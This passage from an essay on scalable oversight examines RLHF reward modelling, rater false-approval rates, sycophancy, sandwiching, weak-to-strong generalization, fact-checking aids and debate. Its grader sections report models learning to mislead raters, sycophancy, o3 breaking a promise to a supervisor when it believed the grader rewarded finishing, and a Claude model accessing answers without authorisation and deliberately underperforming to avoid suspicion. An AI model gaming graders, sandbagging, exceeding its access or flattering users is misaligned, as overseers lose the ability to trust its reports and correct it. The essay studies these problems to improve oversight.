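The zero in the illustration was measured. If the experiment had included no uncheckable outputs, the zero would have been a guess, and the formula would have had no measured value to multiply by their share. Huang calls this an overlap violation. Everyone in the Uganda experiment had completed a grant application and passed a screening, so the results contained no information about people without the initiative to apply. Collecting more data about the participants would not have helped.

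Huang shows that the resulting bias depends on how much of the target the experiment omitted and how differently the omitted cases respond. In the illustration, if 80% of faulty outputs are checkable, the new screen would have to make engineers 80 points worse on the rest to cancel its benefit. If only 10% are checkable, a little over 2 points would be enough, which could easily happen if the extra detail on the screen made engineers more trusting. Not knowing how the screen affects uncheckable outputs therefore matters little in the first case, but in the second it leaves open whether the screen helps at all.

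Researchers can respond by limiting their claims to the cases they have data for. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) points out that the narrower claims no longer answer the question that prompted the study, and proposes covering the remaining cases by combining statistical estimates with a simulation. Sandwiching instead addresses the missing data by studying participants who already cannot check today's output.

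The formula can also fail when there is plenty of data. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which in their example is related to age but has no effect on how people respond to treatment. If New Yorkers learn languages younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skill will tend to differ in age, and so may respond differently. "Checkable" could have the same weakness. Today's checkable errors may be easy to catch partly because they are careless. A system trained on people's approvals might make checkable errors that are better hidden, and the 20 points would then be too high.

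Another assumption is that the treatment does not change *z*. This holds when *z* is a person's age, but it might not hold when *z* is whether an output can be checked. A screen that breaks a long plan into short steps, for example, might make some uncheckable outputs checkable. Researchers would then need to know the share of outputs that are checkable with the new screen, because using the share from the old screen would make the new one look less useful than it is. This matters because scalable oversight is largely an attempt to increase that share.

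Pearl and Bareinboim accept that no findings carry over from one population to another when the two have no mechanism in common. But the non-transfer argument gives no reason to expect this of today's AI users and the people who will oversee superhuman systems, since those overseers will still get tired and still anchor on the first answer they see.

### Checking a proof without following it

How small the checkable share will be depends on premise 2, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good test of that premise. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the non-trivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) recounts that on 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was source code for Lean, a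 program that checks proofs, and came with a four-page note but no paper.

The code was a formal proof 17 million lines long. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it, and might still not understand it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and a computer can do that checking.

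The maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why they were confident. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined carefully. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement and not a similar one. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered.

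Other mathematicians repeated the work. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. Both he and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the company whose model had found the proof. The agent's origin is not worrying here because ordinary checking programs, rather than the agent, judged the proof. Rubinstein also published his scripts so that anyone could rerun them.

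Nobody had to follow the argument to do any of this, and mathematicians knew the result was true before they could explain why. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with help from three AI systems, was 265 pages long on 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

They still had to check the statement and trust the checkers, and neither is automatic. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. The Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice that quickly, but a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. For the classification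 of finite simple groups, a large theorem, the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because people had settled its statement before the proof arrived.

The proof checker Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind that could let a false proof through. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, responded with plans to harden the program and support independent checkers. Equipment can also be an obstacle. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine 13 million lines of Lean code for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a far more powerful machine, so he depended on the company whose work he was checking.

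Premise 2 is therefore too strong as a general claim. A person can be far worse than a system at finding an answer and still be able to confirm it. Fok and Weld compare this with a maze, where finding a route may take a long search but checking one that someone else has drawn is quick. But small changes to the question can remove this advantage. Checking a single route can't establish that the maze has no valid route, or that a valid route is the shortest.

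It is hard to estimate how many tasks resemble the proof. Such a task needs a specification that captures what people want and a program that can check whether the output meets it, and the system must be unable to tamper with that program. Some software tasks qualify. The requirement "no two customers can book the same slot" is precise enough to test, and perhaps to prove. "Delete the duplicate records" becomes testable only once somebody decides what counts as a duplicate, and "write clear code" may never be precise enough.

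Fok and Weld conclude that most tasks do not allow easy verification, and that seems right for most of what people ask of AI. The longest time horizons suggest that checkable tasks may be more common where AI is furthest ahead. Even so, people will probably be unable to check much of what superhuman systems produce, so the argument depends heavily on premise 3.

### What each overseer has to check

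In Fok and Weld's review, the best evidence for premise 3 is the contrast between explanations that let people verify the AI's recommendation and explanations that did not. The person and the AI together outperformed either alone in all five entries with explanations that allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did equally well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld both proposed the theory and decided which explanations qualified.

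They also limit their claim to people deciding individual cases with an AI's advice, and suggest that explanations that don't help there may still be useful for finding faults in a model or auditing it. This limit matters because every overseer has to check something, but not always the quality of the system's answer. Lean illustrates the difference.

Developers don't need a rater where a proof checker can decide which answer is better. Where neither a tool nor the rater can tell, her label is at best noise and at worst rewards whatever looked convincing. Premise 3 therefore seems close to true by definition for a rater who compares answers without help.

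The engineer has to know what an action might do, which can be much easier. Xena describes putting the 13 million lines in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, before trying to compile them, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. That precaution required no understanding of the proof, but it would not be enough if the code had to run on a live system, where the engineer would need to know which of its effects were harmful.

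The reviewer has to compare what an organisation claimed with what it did. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. If it had, a reviewer with a mathematician's help could have exposed the false claim by comparing the theorem stated in the paper with the one stated in the code, without following either proof.

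## Human judgement as a training signal

The non-transfer argument is strong for raters even before any system becomes superhuman, because developers train the model on the raters' choices, including their mistakes. The harm those mistakes do depends on the steps that turn a rater's choice into the model's behaviour.

### From a comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. Asked who South Africa's president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The label records that preference but not the reason for it. The rater may have known the answer, liked the caution or trusted the fuller reply.

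To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden reward, *r*, and that raters tend to choose the answer with the higher one. The standard version of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. For a request *x* and two answers A and B, it gives the probability that a rater prefers A:

`P(A preferred to B | x) = e^r(x,A) / (e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B)) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B))`

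Here `σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)`, which converts any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, raters split evenly. They choose A about 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and about 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change them.

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They adjust it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If *w* is the answer the rater chose in each of *n* comparisons and *l* is the one she rejected, they maximise:

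`(1/n) × Σ log σ(r(x,w) − r(x,l))`

This procedure works well even when raters are careless, because their random mistakes tend to cancel out, but it can't correct a mistake that most raters share. Suppose only 30 of 100 raters choose the patch that works, because the broken one has a better explanation. The best-fitting reward is then about 0.85 lower for the working patch than for the broken one. Hiring 10,000 more raters with the same weakness would only make that estimate more precise.

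### From a score to behaviour

Developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If they did only that, Liu and colleagues warn, the model could drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting any better. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting:

`maximise over π: E[r(x,y)] − τ × E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))]`

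π is the model in training, which gives each possible answer *y* a probability, and π_ref is the model at the start of training. The first term is the average predicted reward. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

The size of τ determines how much training exaggerates the raters' preferences. For any two answers, the model that best meets this objective satisfies:

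`π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/τ)`

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters prefer a longer patch to a shorter one 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) and that the starting model was equally likely to write either. If τ is 1, the trained model will also choose the longer patch over the shorter one 60% of the time. If τ is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model will choose the longer patch about 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this result, but it explains how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model.

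The penalty also restrains good changes, so a high τ keeps the model from learning much from raters' sound judgements as well as from exploiting their mistakes.

### How much of the judging people still do

By 2026, leading developers had added other sources of training signal but still used human raters. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 describes training the model towards the values in a written constitution and using synthetic data from other models. It also says Anthropic hires crowd workers for "preference selection", as well as for safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

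OpenAI used a similar mixture for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from three earlier GPT models, interactions with ChatGPT and Codex users whose settings allowed this use, and examples that experienced professionals helped to create. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI improved its alignment partly by changing how it graded the model during that stage. The system card for GPT-5.6 also mentions information that OpenAI's human trainers and researchers provided or generated.

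The public summary gives total amounts of text, images, audio and video, but not how much came from each source, so it is hard to say what share of answers people still judge. That share has probably fallen considerably, since an AI model or a test program can judge far more answers than a paid rater can. Mitchell and colleagues describe an economic shift towards AI feedback. People seem to be moving towards work that a program can't easily do, such as devising realistic tasks and writing down principles.

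Replacing a human rater removes the rater's weaknesses only if the replacement doesn't share them. A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on how confident an explanation sounds. But an AI rater trained on human comparisons may well score confident explanations higher, because it learned from people who did. Software tests can also reward a broken patch if they don't cover the broken part. A *grader* is whatever scores a model's output in training, whether it is a person, a reward model or a program. With any grader, there is a danger of training the model to exploit the grader's mistakes.

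### A false-approval rate that training can change

Fatigue or a new screen may change an engineer's false-approval rate. A rater's false-approval rate can also change because of her own earlier ratings, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that half of an agent's outputs are right, and that the rater accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Training then shifts the wrong outputs towards ones that look right, and the rater now accepts 60% of them. The agent is still right only half the time. For every 1,000 outputs, the results are:

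| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 500 | 475 | 475 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 500 | 50 | 300 |
| Total accepted | 525 | 775 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 9.5% | 38.7% |

The acceptance rate rose from 52.5% to 77.5%, but the agent got no better at its job, and the share of accepted work that was wrong quadrupled. A developer who looked only at approvals could mistake the higher acceptance rate for improvement.

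A rater can accept more wrong outputs after training even if she is as careful as before. Suppose she always accepts 4% of careless errors and 64% of polished ones. If one wrong output in ten is polished, she accepts 10% of wrong outputs. If training raises the polished share to fourteen in fifteen, she accepts 60%. Spam filters have a similar problem, because spammers keep using whatever gets through.

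A more capable agent could make up for this by making fewer errors. In the illustration, it would have to be right about 86% of the time, up from 50%, to bring the share of wrong outputs among those accepted back to 9.5%. Training should help it reach that accuracy where a grader can recognise right answers. But a study of how often raters catch an untrained model's errors can't show which of the two effects will be larger.

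### Evidence from people who judged a trained model

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how often people approved models' incorrect outputs before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. On the reading task, the false-approval rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On the programming task, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings.

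The participants did not seem to be trying less hard. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's broken programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a participant wrote.

The training that produced these figures had serious flaws. If it had been realistic, the figures would be close to a direct demonstration of the worked example. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for being persuasive but not for being true. When the three researchers fixed these problems in one of the three settings and switched to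 a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting its grader.

They did not repeat the part with human participants or retrain models in the other two settings, so their work doesn't show that ordinary training leaves raters' judgement intact. But it does mean nobody should use the original percentages to estimate how much ordinary training misleads people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

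The flawed version may still be informative about harder tasks. A grader that can't tell right from wrong gives a model no reward for being right, whether a passage is missing or the problem is beyond the grader's abilities. But this comparison is only suggestive, because when the critics restored the missing-passage flaws and kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

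### Sycophancy

The evidence is broader for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews studies that found it in medical conversations, political questions and theorem proving. Some kinds of sycophancy grew stronger after training on human feedback, possibly because raters favoured agreeable answers.

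*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates. It credits Shapira and colleagues with describing how training can amplify sycophancy. If answers that endorse the user's view already tend to earn high rewards, the reward model learns agreement as a feature of good answers, and training then makes agreement more common.

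*Via Negativa* concludes that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. That seems right if developers keep asking the same people the same question, for the same reason that 10,000 extra raters didn't help the working patch. But calling the problem unfixable is too strong, because developers could, for example, hide the user's opinion from the rater or ask her to check a specific claim instead of choosing the better answer.

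Users' ratings may be even easier to exploit, because the person rating the model is also the person it flatters. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which sycophantic models validated users more often than humans judging the same situations did, and users preferred and trusted those models. They warn that the human rater can become "the exploitable part of the reward channel". The same danger arises if a company trains its agent on engineers' approvals.

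### Models that learn what their grader wants

A model may be sycophantic only because training made agreeable answers more likely, without having any idea of who is grading it. A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when it knows that its developers want something else. This is hard to detect because the model behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

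*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described company leaders who preferred honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing the task. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

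The difference between the two copies shows how much the belief about the grader affected the model's behaviour:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader would reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly, on average, across 14 coding evaluations. When the documents instead set users' preferences against those of company leaders, with no grader involved, the effect changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better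 at absorbing the documents.

The experiment used an automated grader and models without safety training, so it doesn't show how often a finished product would behave this way towards a human rater. But other models have shown related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI now measures how often GPT-6 Astra reasons in writing about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, which OpenAI calls "verbalized metagaming".

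If a model learns to do what earns high ratings, those ratings become weaker evidence of how it will behave when nobody is grading it. More careful rating would not solve this, because it would give the model even more incentive to behave well while being rated.

### What research on raters can still offer

An error rate measured in one rater study is therefore especially unlikely to hold for the next model, though such rates are fragile in any study of overseers. Studying the same raters before and after the model is trained is more useful, because it measures how much training changes the error rate. Wen and colleagues used the right design for this, although their model training had faults.

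The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* asks how to get a good training signal from people who know less than the model they are judging. It suggests pooling several raters' answers, giving more weight to confident ones, and letting raters discuss a case before they decide. Pooling should help when raters make different mistakes, but it won't help much if they all trust the same polished explanation. Weighting by confidence could do harm if training the model makes people more confident in wrong answers, as seemed to happen in Wen and colleagues' reading task. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) instead studies how AI could help the rater judge.

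Researchers need to test each of these proposals on a model that has been trained on the resulting judgements. Otherwise, they will know only that the proposal works on errors that have not yet been optimised to evade it.

### Saying what one wants

So far the rater's job has been to recognise a correct answer, and AISI's agenda likewise assumes that each output has a true quality that somebody could in principle discover. But some questions, such as whether the booking agent should give regular customers first choice of appointments, depend on what the company and its customers want. Even a system that outperforms every programmer has no special authority on that.

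In the 2024 post *Human-AI Complementarity*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that people will need to keep contributing to training and evaluation. They started from the idea that something counts as a human value only if people hold it. If nobody would endorse an AI system's action, even under the best conditions for thinking it over, then the action is not in line with human values. They added that values change, so a system that once matched them could later stop matching them.

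They did not claim that people always describe their values accurately. A tired rater with a few minutes per case may well give an answer she would later reject. In reply to a reader's criticism, they suggested a slower procedure for writing an AI system's constitution. Carefully chosen participants would answer and discuss a series of questions, and the system would turn their answers into draft principles and show how it would apply them. The participants could then object to the draft, and the system could point out where their objections contradicted their earlier statements.

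The reader doubted that human answers were reliable enough for so much to depend on them. People answer differently in different contexts, and they may disagree with their own answers when asked about them. They may even prefer the result of a non-human process. The reader also expected AI to become able to predict how people will behave in new situations. Such an AI could predict a committee's verdict on a system's proposals, so the system could use that prediction instead of holding a meeting. A real meeting might even be worse, because the system could manipulate the committee members.

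Bridgers and colleagues replied that, to know whether the predictions were accurate, someone would have to compare them with what people actually say, and keep doing so as values changed. They accepted that accurate predictions could reduce the need for human input, but warned that a capable system might also learn to deceive the people relying on it.

Predicting human judgements could probably replace most of the need to ask people for them, and reward models already do this crudely. But a predictor such as a reward model can be accurate on ordinary cases and still fail on unusual ones. Training steers the AI towards those unusual cases, because wrong predictions there earn it the most reward. Checks on a random sample of ordinary cases could miss such failures.

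Someone also has to decide what the system should predict. A rater's first reaction, her opinion after a month's thought and a committee's verdict may all differ, and accurate predictions of all three would not show which to follow. Because that choice is a question of values, people's part in training seems unlikely to disappear, though it could become much smaller, perhaps limited to choosing the standard and checking the predictions against it.

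This special authority has limits. People can misjudge what they want when a system flatters them, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research on conversations that users rated favourably even as their beliefs or values drifted away from reality. Having made a request also doesn't enable people to tell whether a system has fulfilled it. The booking company's customers can decide that everyone should have an equal chance at a slot, but they would still need a way to check whether the agent's patch treats them equally.

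## Experiments that help people judge stronger models

A rater who can't tell which of two patches is better might be able to with help. Researchers test such help through sandwiching and similar experiments, in which people or models that know less judge a model that knows more. How well these experiments represent oversight of superhuman models depends on where the capability gap comes from and what kind of finding the researchers want to generalize.

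### Two early stand-ins

In a 2022 sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues gave people a chat assistant and two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice exam questions, from high-school to professional level. QuALITY tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the whole story. Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then 100 more alone. The researchers scored the answers against existing answer keys.

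| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

These figures exclude two participants, one from each set, who scored 84% and 89% unaided. Excluding them preserved the gap, but it also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

People with the model may have beaten both people alone and the model alone because they questioned it well. Participants described cross-examining it, for example by resetting the conversation and asking about each option separately, and that skill might remain useful with a stronger model. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that on MMLU, people who ended up with the right answer had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with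 5.6 for those who didn't. They suspect that participants answered what they already knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy would also beat both people alone and the model alone, without anyone catching a mistake, but it would stop working once the model knew everything its users knew. The reanalysis doesn't settle the matter, because longer conversations may be a sign of harder questions, and QuALITY didn't show the same pattern in message counts.

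Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a small model. They trained it on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels, and trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels to find the best score it could reach. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

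`PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)`

If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that did no better than its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions. OpenAI's summary, *Weak to strong generalization*, places the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The results were much worse for predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, and the confidence technique did not work there. That exception is important because reward models learn to predict preferences from raters' choices.

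Burns and colleagues list two remaining differences between their experiments and the real problem. The first, imitation saliency, is that a superhuman model will probably be good at predicting human behaviour, so it could easily learn to imitate its raters' mistakes, whereas GPT-4 may have been less able to predict a small model's mistakes. The second, pretraining leakage, is that GPT-4's training data already included text by people who could do such tasks well. A superhuman model's training data would contain no superhuman examples, so its best performance might be harder to draw out.

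Both differences make the experiment easier than the real problem, so its method is more likely to carry over than its percentages. The study also supports the idea that a capable model can learn the task behind the labels, not only the labels themselves. Raters' mistakes therefore do not necessarily limit what a model learns, although this experiment had no human raters.

### Sending people what the AI is unsure about

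Jain and colleagues chose a task that an AI rater already did better than most people, and looked for cases where people could still contribute. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the rater 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

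The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people recruited online were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote among them raised this to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall.

A short formula reproduces that result and shows what it depends on. If *s* is the share of items sent to people, *h* is people's accuracy on them and *a* is the AI's:

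`combined accuracy = AI accuracy + s × (h − a)`

`87.7% + 0.146 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 89.3%`

The formula doesn't include the average gap between the AI and people, so people can still help an AI that is far better overall, provided that its confidence is a good guide to where it fails and that people don't fail in the same places. But if the next AI rater scored 75% on those 280 sentences, sending them to the same people would make the result worse. The ranking therefore depends on this pair of raters, though the search for a useful division of labour can be repeated with others. The 89.3% may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on.

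The method also misses errors on sentences the AI is confident about, because no person would see those sentences. The published percentages imply that about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were of this kind.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. They compared nine displays against no assistance, using a separate group of raters for each. Only the display of the AI's search results and selected quotations significantly improved accuracy. The table gives the scores on the 280 sentences, split by whether the AI's verdict was right.

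| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other two figures) | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong, which is over-reliance. The AI was wrong on about four in ten of these sentences, so the harm nearly cancelled the benefit. Showing the verdict alone caused no significant over-reliance, but adding a confidence score or the reasoning did. This is probably because raters given a supported verdict look for faults in the AI's case instead of deciding for themselves whether the sentence is true. Quotations leave the conclusion to the rater and can be useful even when the AI has misread them.

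Telling raters that the AI could be wrong did not prevent this. Nor did a bonus worth an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy.

When the researchers repeated the quotations display with more raters per sentence, the majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. But people who had taken part before could join that round, so practice may explain some of the increase. The comparison between 73.3% and 67.3% is better evidence of the display's own effect, because those groups worked over the same period.

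In a later round, after the raters had practised, the quotations no longer helped. Unassisted raters scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% on the hard sentences. Showing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy on the hard sentences to 70.0%. Practised raters had probably learned to find similar evidence for themselves. The AI's verdicts were no more accurate than before, so raters who had improved lost more accuracy by deferring to them. Jain and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they warn that a form of assistance that suits raters at first may not suit them later.

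The ranking of displays thus changed even though the AI stayed the same. People still tended to defer to a supported verdict, so that tendency is more likely than the ranking to transfer. The study can't show whether quotations would help people judge claims that no human fact-checker could settle, because trained people had settled every sentence in it. The sentences also came from a chatbot of late 2023 and early 2024, whose errors may have been easier to check than those of current systems.

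### When it is hard to beat simply agreeing

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which the AI's answer was right 75% of the time and participants knew little about the subject. Each question had two possible answers and covered law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language.

In one study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time. In the other, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. That half scored 73%, and the rest scored 74%. The suggestions may have been poor, since experts judged only about 40% of them likely to help.

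The freelancers became more confident in the AI's answers after doing their own research, even when those answers were wrong. This was also true of those paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated evidence for any detail in an answer as evidence for its conclusion. Such confirmation bias is consistent with the fact-checking results, where raters did better when they weren't shown the verdict. The projects point to the same mechanism, although one reports a success and the other results were null.

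Why agreeing is so hard to beat can be shown with a little arithmetic. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, and an overseer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but also overturns a share *m* of its right ones. Compared with always agreeing, she changes accuracy by:

`(1 − a) × c − a × m`

An overseer who corrects 40% of wrong answers and overturns 10% of right ones adds 2.5 percentage points to accuracy if the AI is right 75% of the time, but subtracts 7.5 if it is right 95% of the time. Her skill is the same in both cases, as is her false-approval rate of 60%. Studies should therefore report the two rates, *c* and *m*, separately, as well as whether the team beat the AI. An overseer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal.

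Some of the ways participants caught errors are also unlikely to last. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which the person was right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together by probing the model in different ways, or did both. People would find no contradictions in the answers of a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deceiving.

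### Hearing both sides

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that if one copy makes a false claim, the other will expose it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on debate and related arrangements, with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison called consultancy, one model argued for a single answer, which could be right or wrong, and accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

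*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar ranking for claims about COVID-19, with a gain of 6.9% from debate and a loss of 1.3% from consultancy. Two experiments on different subjects reasonably support preferring debate to a single advocate who may be wrong. The accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive, because a judge guessing between two answers would be right half the time. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related point that the debate had not covered, the increase from 50.6% to 58.4% was not significant.

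Debate does not reliably beat other kinds of help. Jain and colleagues tried a one-round version that showed raters two full write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts. It avoided over-reliance, but raters scored 64.9%, no better than without assistance. They had twice as much text to read as with any other display and may have ignored the write-ups. In the GPT-3.5 study by Recchia and colleagues, people who first read arguments for both answers were no more accurate overall, though they did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

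Earlier experiments suggest a reason for the mixed record. According to the review by Carro and colleagues, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without such an advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate may therefore be useful only when the debaters are more capable than the judge, which would make it more promising for superhuman systems than the division of labour in the fact-checking study.

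But a wider gap may also make debaters more persuasive when they are wrong. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters to win, but Wells and colleagues did, using a weaker AI model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. However, Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that training with debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary AI feedback.

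Weak AI judges are also an uncertain substitute for people in these experiments. In one comparison by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges imitating particular kinds of people scored 78.5% with debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. Researchers therefore need to check that a ranking established with AI judges holds for people before asking whether it holds for superhuman systems.

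### Judging a critique instead of an answer

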